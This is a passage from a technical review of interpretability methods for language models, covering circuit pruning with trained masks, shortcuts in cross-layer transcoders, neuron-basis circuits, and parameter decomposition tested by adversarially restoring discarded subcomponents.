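A narrow task puts few constraints on a mask. Drori's pronoun prompts used ten names and had two possible answers, while there are about 10⁷² ways to choose 30 nodes from even 3,000. Training can therefore find a set whose removal happens to cancel effects in a way that matches the target output. Testing connections together helps a mask keep partners and drop redundant routes, but it can also produce a circuit that the model never used.

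Drori's masked CLT is much more constrained, because it has to reproduce activations throughout the model on ordinary text. This makes its connections more credible, but also helps explain why each feature still needed about 100 of them. Attribution graphs avoid the problem in a different way, because their edges measure contributions in the intact model and aren't chosen to produce the right answer. Drori expects such graphs to be more faithful for this reason, but didn't test them.

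Gao and colleagues checked three circuits more thoroughly, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple and used the results to predict mistakes in the unpruned model. The circuit for nested lists averages a signal for opening brackets over the text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the unpruned model did make that mistake. A circuit assembled by accident would be unlikely to lead to a correct prediction like this. For the 16-fold difference in size, they relied on trained masks across all the tasks and did not check each circuit in this way.

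They also found that removing a circuit badly damaged performance on its task. This doesn't always happen in sparse models. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse version of GPT-2 small and looked for circuits on four tasks. On two of them, removing the circuit hardly hurt performance or even improved it. Backups could explain this, or the model may not have been using the circuit. The model was also much less sparse, with about a third of its weights remaining, and Yan and colleagues ranked nodes by gradient attribution instead of training a mask.

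A trained mask is therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses. Researchers can test a circuit on prompts where the rules it might be following predict different outputs, and check whether its nodes behave the same way in the intact model. They can also restore some discarded nodes, chosen at random or by an adversary trying to make the circuit fail.

Even a faithful circuit in a sparse model may not describe the dense models that people use. To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This suggests that the two models represent the type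 of mark in a similar way, but not that the dense model computes it through the same few connections.

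## Changing the units instead of the threshold

A pruning rule can only keep or remove connections that are already in the graph. Turner, Wu and Batson suspected that better units would leave fewer connections to consider. Units can also introduce errors. If a dictionary of features leaves out a step of the computation, changing the threshold cannot restore it.

### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

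CLTs are prone to this error because a feature in an early layer can write directly to every later layer. A small network with known weights shows how. It has two MLP layers and four inputs, *a* to *d*, each either 1 or −1, and it computes whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons, such as ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), which outputs 1 only when *a* is 1 and *b* is −1. The second layer adds the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, so it outputs 1 only when both pairs differ.

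A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the inputs whose answer is yes and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. This CLT's graph has arrows from the inputs to the answer but none from the intermediate results to the answer, even though cutting that link in the real network destroys the answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept both steps.

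The training penalty favours the shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors, so one feature with four decoder vectors of length 1 counts as √4, or 2, while four features with one such vector each count as 4 in total. Extending an early feature to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

Larger models show signs of the same thing. In GPT-2 small, a CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. The two kinds of graph can also suggest different mechanisms. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". A per-layer graph of this prediction included features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing these features made the model predict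 "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT graph had no equivalent features and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. Nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, and per-layer transcoders may also introduce false steps, but the intervention is fairly good evidence that the CLT left something out.

One objection to the toy example is that a shortcut's unfaithfulness matters only when it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, so the example should include some. For instance, if *a* is 2, *b* is −1, and *c* and *d* are both 1, the first layer outputs one 2 and three zeros, and the real network outputs yes although *c* equals *d*. A lookup table built for the 16 original inputs wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake. But matching outputs can't settle whether a shortcut is faithful, because two methods of multiplying can agree on every pair of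 numbers and still work differently.

The obvious remedy is to penalise each decoder vector separately. In an informal trial on Qwen 3, this hardly changed how active features were spread across the layers, so the penalty may be only part of the cause.

### Circuits made of neurons

A researcher can avoid substitute features altogether by using the model's own neurons, which leave no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the subject-verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. The measure *m* again compares the right and wrong verb forms, this time by their logits, and ablated units again stay at their average activation. The researchers score each circuit twice:

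faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit intact − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated),

completeness = (*m* with only the circuit ablated − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it can do the task. (Ameisen and colleagues' completeness score for attribution graphs is a different measure, for which higher is better.) Suppose *m* is 5 for the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If *m* is 4.6 with only the circuit intact and 1.4 with only the circuit ablated, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.9 and a completeness of 0.1.

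With two changes to the method, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations one step earlier, where each neuron has its own nonlinearity, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which freezes the network's nonlinear parts at their values on the prompt and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, so part of the apparent advantage of autoencoder features came from how researchers had scored the neurons.

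Two hundred neurons are enough for one grammatical choice, but preserving all of a model's predictions takes far more. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. That limit comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), whose test model stayed within it using the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that process a given token. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased, but the number rose about twentyfold, which allows up to about 400 times as many connections between them.

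Those connections can also interfere, because Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 460,000 MLP neurons but a residual stream of only 4,096 dimensions. Arora and colleagues' test ablates whole neurons and keeps every connection among the remaining 200, including any accidental ones.

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons write rather than which connections between them matter, but one of their results is relevant to pruning. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Removing these neurons one at a time would therefore probably understate their importance.

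### Transcoder features that match a neuron

Choosing between neurons and transcoder features may matter less than it seems, because many features are close copies of neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder is similar to a neuron's input direction and its decoder is similar to the same neuron's output direction, with both cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. They accounted for 58% and 83% of all feature activations in those models, because they fire much more often than other features.

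In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder but one, which had about 38%. Stricter pruning barely changed this. On Gemma 3 4B, the share stayed between 56% and 61% whether the graph kept 10 features per token or 100. In early layers, the share was at most a third and fell as pruning tightened. A strict threshold therefore doesn't reduce a graph to features that correspond to neurons.

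This matters because the other features are less closely tied to the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B with different random seeds. In the largest, with a million features, about 91% of the neuron features had a close match in a second training run, compared with roughly 1% of the other features. Neuron features also accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder and the real MLP on how the output responds to small changes in the input. If a feature appears in only one training run, so do its virtual weights, and a strong connection to it may reflect that transcoder more than the model.

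But the remaining features aren't all arbitrary. In that largest dictionary, about half of the features that recurred were not neuron features. Transcoders also represent some specific things that single neurons don't, such as two-word phrases. For 1,500 of these phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 76% of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. A graph made only of neurons would have to represent such a phrase with a combination of nodes, and pruning some of those nodes could break up the combination.

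### Dividing the weights

Features and neurons describe a model's activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead divides up the model's weights. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction **v** and writes one direction **u**. Given an input **x**, a subcomponent contributes (**v** · **x**)**u** to the matrix's output. A small correction makes up any difference between the sum and the original matrix.

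The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, including its attention layers. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 had any effect, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Allowing up to eight times as many subcomponents hardly changed the number in use, whereas larger transcoders kept adding narrower features, which means the graph has more connections. When the model ran with only the subcomponents judged necessary at each token, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level it had first reached after about 12% of its training.

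Keeping the original architecture also avoids a problem with substitute models, where errors in earlier layers can make later layers less accurate. Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders to match the model's final predictions. These transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each received the real model's activations, as in training, but by about 3 when each received the slightly wrong activations that earlier transcoders had produced. The parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case. However, its subcomponents varied more between training runs than the features of ordinary per-layer transcoders did. The average best-match similarity was about 0.5 for the subcomponents and 0.8 for the features, so the method doesn't necessarily find the one correct set of units, if there is one.

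### Restoring what the circuit discarded

To decide which subcomponents are necessary, a second network gives each one an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at each token. The usual test of a circuit would then switch off everything unimportant and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues require more. They multiply each subcomponent by

*g* + (1 − *g*) × *r*,

where *r* can be any number from 0 to 1. If *g* is 1, the result is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If *g* is 0, the result is *r*, so the subcomponent can be on, off or anywhere in between. The output should stay nearly the same for every combination of these settings.

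A simple example shows why this is stricter. Suppose the circuit alone gives the right answer a score of 2, and there are two discarded subcomponents, A and B. A adds 3 to this score and B subtracts 3.

| A | B | Score of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 |
| Off | Off | 2 |
| On | Off | 5 |
| Off | On | −1 |

Switching off both A and B changes nothing, so a circuit without them would pass the usual test. But the score is correct only because A and B cancel, and someone relying on an explanation that omits them would wrongly predict that removing A alone has no effect. Both are important under the stricter rule.

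There are too many combinations to test, so training uses two kinds of sample. One sets each *r* at random. The other is adversarial. It starts from some setting of all the *r* values, calculates which small changes would make the output worse, applies them, and repeats. Random sampling rarely produces the damaging combinations because, with hundreds of discarded parts, about as many will push the answer up as down. An adversarial search can restore only those that push it down.

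The same procedure can prune a circuit for one prediction. The researchers freeze the subcomponents, start from their importances on a single prompt, and lower as many importances as possible while keeping the chosen word likely. They repeat the random and adversarial tests throughout. Gao and colleagues also trained masks to find a small sufficient set, as did Drori, but both kept the deleted nodes at one fixed value.

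### Six subcomponents or 150

In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues pruned the subcomponents for this prediction twice, once with the adversarial test and once with every discarded subcomponent switched off. The first run kept 150 subcomponents and the second kept six. The table shows the probability of "her" under each treatment of the discarded subcomponents.

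| Discarded subcomponents | Circuit of 6 | Circuit of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Restored at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Restored adversarially | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The small circuit is easy to explain. Four of its six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", mainly through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also gives the right pronoun for "The lady lost her crown". These two pathways are also the strongest in the large circuit, so the six subcomponents are probably a real part of the mechanism.

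The other 144 still matter. The six make "her" likely, but nothing in the small circuit suppresses the pathways that favour other words. Switching off the discarded parts hides this because it switches off those pathways too. The probability of 0.895 is a warning sign, since a faithful account of the model should give about 0.586. Random restoration didn't reveal the problem, and pruning with random tests alone kept just 14 subcomponents, which also failed the adversarial test.

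A second example compares the pruned circuit with the full model on the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to predict the closing bracket after "v". Removing a group of attention subcomponents in the second layer from the full model lowers the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same group from the pruned circuit leaves the probability at almost 1 if the discarded parts are switched off, but lowers it to 0.021 if they are restored adversarially. The adversarial version therefore gives a much better idea of what the removal does, although a low number is expected from a test designed to lower the probability.

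The 150-part circuit also has weaknesses. Its probability of 1.000 with the rest switched off is even further from 0.586, probably because the pruning rewarded a high probability for "her" instead of a match with the model's own prediction. An adversarial search of only four steps still lowered it to 0.443. Some of its subcomponents may also be unnecessary, since the test would keep both A and B in the earlier example even though the model predicts equally well with both removed. But the circuit doesn't seem specific to one prompt. When the researchers pruned "The prince lost his crown" the same way, 95 of the 150 subcomponents reappeared at the same positions.

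### How strong the test should be

A stronger adversarial search isn't always better, because it can exploit interference. Suppose 100 subcomponents that have nothing to do with a prompt each shift the answer's score by 0.1, half up and half down, so that together they cancel. A search that switches off the 50 positive ones lowers the score by 5, and the only way to pass the test is to call all 100 important. The circuit would then include the accidental effects that pruning is meant to remove.

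Bushnaq and colleagues limit this in two ways. While training the decomposition, they make the search use the same settings on many texts at once, so that it can't adapt to the quirks of one text. When pruning for a single prompt, they let the search alter only subcomponents that were important for some prediction on that prompt, and they set the rest randomly.

Even so, the result depends on how long the search runs. Across a batch of ordinary text, the KL divergence from the real model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give less than 11. Some of this damage must come from faults in the decomposition and some may come from harmless interference, but the total doesn't separate the two. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, but suggest that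 a decomposition should at least withstand the removals researchers actually want to make.

Parameter subcomponents also have virtual weights, with **u** as the decoder vector and **v** as the encoder vector. About 10,000 active subcomponents share a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so many of these weights will be non-zero by accident. Each edge in the "princess" graph is the product of the source's activation, its importance, and its direct effect on the target. This removes edges from sources that don't matter on the prompt. But if the pruning keeps two subcomponents that overlap by accident, the edge between them stays in the graph, and the adversarial test never removes only that edge.
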